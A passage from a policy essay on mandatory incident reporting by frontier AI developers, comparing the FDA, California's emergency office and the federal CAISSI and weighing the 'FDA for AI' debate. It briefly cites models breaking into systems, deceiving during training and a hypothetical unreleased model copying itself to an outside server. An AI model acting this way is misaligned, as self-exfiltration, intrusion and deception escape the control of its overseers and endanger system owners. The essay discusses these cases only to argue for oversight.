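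Publicity is the main pressure behind the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent board members to review the audits. None of these measures requires them to report incidents to the government. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

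These pressures make the third step of the argument too strong. Anthropic publicly disclosed its own break-ins within a week of discovering them, with no approval decision pending. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare incident. A law cannot rely on every company reporting as quickly as Anthropic did, so it needs penalties large enough to matter and a way to check company records.

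### A design for reporting by AI developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system that does not depend on approval. Developers would report how they build and use their models, the risks and harms, and the measures against them. The first kind of information would go only to government, while the other two would also go to other developers and independent experts. Reports on harm would include near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, so developers would report these even if nobody had been hurt.

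Sharing information only with developers that contributed reports would encourage companies to join. If the system were voluntary, companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Reports sent to competitors could be anonymous, while suitably secure government bodies would learn the developer's name.

Reciprocity might work well for a weakness that several developers share, such as the poorly isolated tests of 2026. It gives a developer less reason to report an embarrassing incident that would teach the others little. It also does not help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which may need a warning but have no reports to trade.

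Kolt and colleagues recommend that a mandatory system include legal protection for companies that report, sanctions for careless or deliberate misreporting, and funding for the government bodies involved. They acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. When they wrote, an order by President Biden already required developers to give the federal government certain safety test results. President Trump revoked it in 2025, and US lawmakers have since adopted only part of Kolt and colleagues' proposal.

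| Element of the proposal | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reports to government | In force in California and due in New York in January, mostly for incidents involving death or injury |
| Reports of near misses and dangerous abilities | Proposed in the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Information on risk assessments | California receives summaries of large developers' assessments of internal use |
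| Sharing with other developers and experts | California will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| Legal protection for those who report | The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop others from using a report as evidence against the developer |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation in California, for large developers |

Sharing is the least developed element. An annual summary may reach other developers a year after they could have used the warning, whereas investigators in US drug trials receive safety reports during the trial.

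### Who could act on a report within days?

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: the ability to keep information secure, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The FDA has most of these for drugs. It spends roughly $7 billion a year on all its work, nearly half of it from company fees. Its reviewers already hold the sponsor's application when a report arrives, so they can compare a new liver injury with the animal studies.

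California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It also runs a round-the-clock warning centre and houses the state's cybersecurity centre, which make it better placed to receive an urgent report about a break-in. But judging whether a model's deception in training points to a wider danger takes different expertise.

The federal government's specialists work at a small Commerce Department unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. The unit has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

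| | FDA, for drug trials | California emergency office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies report incidents to it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it demand further information? | Yes, and inspect records | Not under SB 53's reporting section | No, it depends on cooperation |
| Can it stop the product? | Yes, by telephone if necessary | No | No |

If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 40 people. At two working days per report, they could handle 100 reports a week if they did nothing else. The FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases received about 340 rapid reports a week from 2006 to 2014. A broad AI reporting law could therefore overwhelm the centre even if only a few companies had to comply.

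In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Sexton wants the centre to have at least $100 million a year, roughly seven to ten times its current budget.

More money would not settle who controls the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and funding. Both could be right, but developers are less likely to trust a recipient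 with bad news if they think politics will decide the response.

Suppose a developer reports on a Friday evening that an unreleased model has copied itself to an outside server. Emergency staff in California could read the report that night and forward it to Washington. CAISSI's specialists could probably understand it by Monday, but they would need the developer's permission to examine the model. The commerce secretary could issue another export control directive. According to Cato, the Fable directive barred access by foreign nationals, so a similar one might not stop the developer's American staff from using the model internally. Until Congress creates a more suitable power, only the developer can reliably stop the model over the weekend.

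Reports could also go to regulators that already have powers over the danger in question. Bommasani and colleagues suggest this for harm that AI causes after release, and the same idea could apply before release. For instance, a power company's regulator could order a vulnerable system offline even though it has no authority over the model that broke in. This would protect the target quickly if somebody passed on the report, but the model could still attack another target.

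### Secrets that are also dangerous

A leak from the FDA's confidential drug files could help a competitor but would rarely endanger the public. Carpenter notes that nobody is likely to seize a failed drug for another use, while little except strong cybersecurity prevents others from misusing an AI model.

An AI incident report may explain how to break into a system that its owner has not yet fixed, or show that a model can help design a biological weapon. An authority that collected such reports from every developer would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Each office that received a copy would increase the risk of a leak.

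The system Kolt and colleagues propose does not fully solve this problem. By default, only government would receive details of training methods, while government, competitors and outside experts would all receive evidence of dangerous abilities, so the system would protect some trade secrets more tightly than some information about hazards. However, it would require experts to keep information secure and let developers share the most sensitive material only with certain government bodies.

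A safer rule would give each recipient the information it needs to act. If a model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, the software's maker needs the full technical details at once. Hospitals need to know which machines to disconnect. The AI authority needs to know what the model did and which safeguards failed, and the public can learn the details after the repair. A dangerous biological ability is harder to handle because the details may never be safe to publish, whatever repairs are made. The authority could still disclose that it received a report and what it decided.

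Secrecy also protects officials from criticism. The White House finalised its unpublished framework for testing models in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, both sets the classified standard for which models qualify and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance assess the standards independently.

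The FDA shows that an agency can keep some information secret and still inform the public. It edits companies' documents for release and publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies' conclusions. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's role in producing this knowledge one of the agency's most useful lessons for AI. But much of this work happens when a drug is approved or afterward, so an AI reporting law without an approval decision would have to set its own publication date.

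### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The Trump administration has moved away from the FDA comparison that its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, used in May. Later that month the president postponed an order on AI, saying it "could have been a blocker". Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) notes that the leaked draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said that needing "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports that the United States took the same position at a G20 meeting in September, warning other large economies that such a system would delay new products.

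David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", bases his objection on competition with China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On that estimate, a 30-day wait for approval would use up about 11 to 16% of the lead. This is a serious objection to approval but a much weaker one to reporting, since a developer can keep working after it sends a report and would pause only if something had gone badly wrong.

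Sexton argues for mandatory vetting because a company can leave a voluntary system at any time. He wants decisions to be time-limited and as transparent as practicable, and to leave room for competition. Either a properly funded CAISSI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. He warns that auditors who depend on developers for payment may become "rubber stamps", and that a government agency may be slow or open to White House interference. Vetting would also help with reporting, because the reviewer could check a developer's reports against tests it ran itself. His system would still need a separate duty to report during internal use, because much of that use comes before the review. He accepts that oversight should run throughout development.

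Cato instead concludes from the same episode that Congress should set a narrow regime that covers only significant risks and clearly limits what officials can do. A reporting duty could fit that regime if the law defined reportable events precisely and let developers challenge any restriction that followed. Cato would probably object to triggers as broad as those in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which depend partly on what a model can do.

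The AI Now Institute wants companies to show that their systems bring benefits as well as to disclose harm. Incident reports can't provide evidence of benefits. When the FDA decides whether a cancer trial may continue after a death, it can weigh the risk against the drug's possible benefit to patients with few other treatments. An AI authority that received only incident reports would have no comparable basis for deciding which risks were worth taking. The institute also expects record-keeping duties to help later enforcement, since investigators would have documents to examine even if no one had approved the model.
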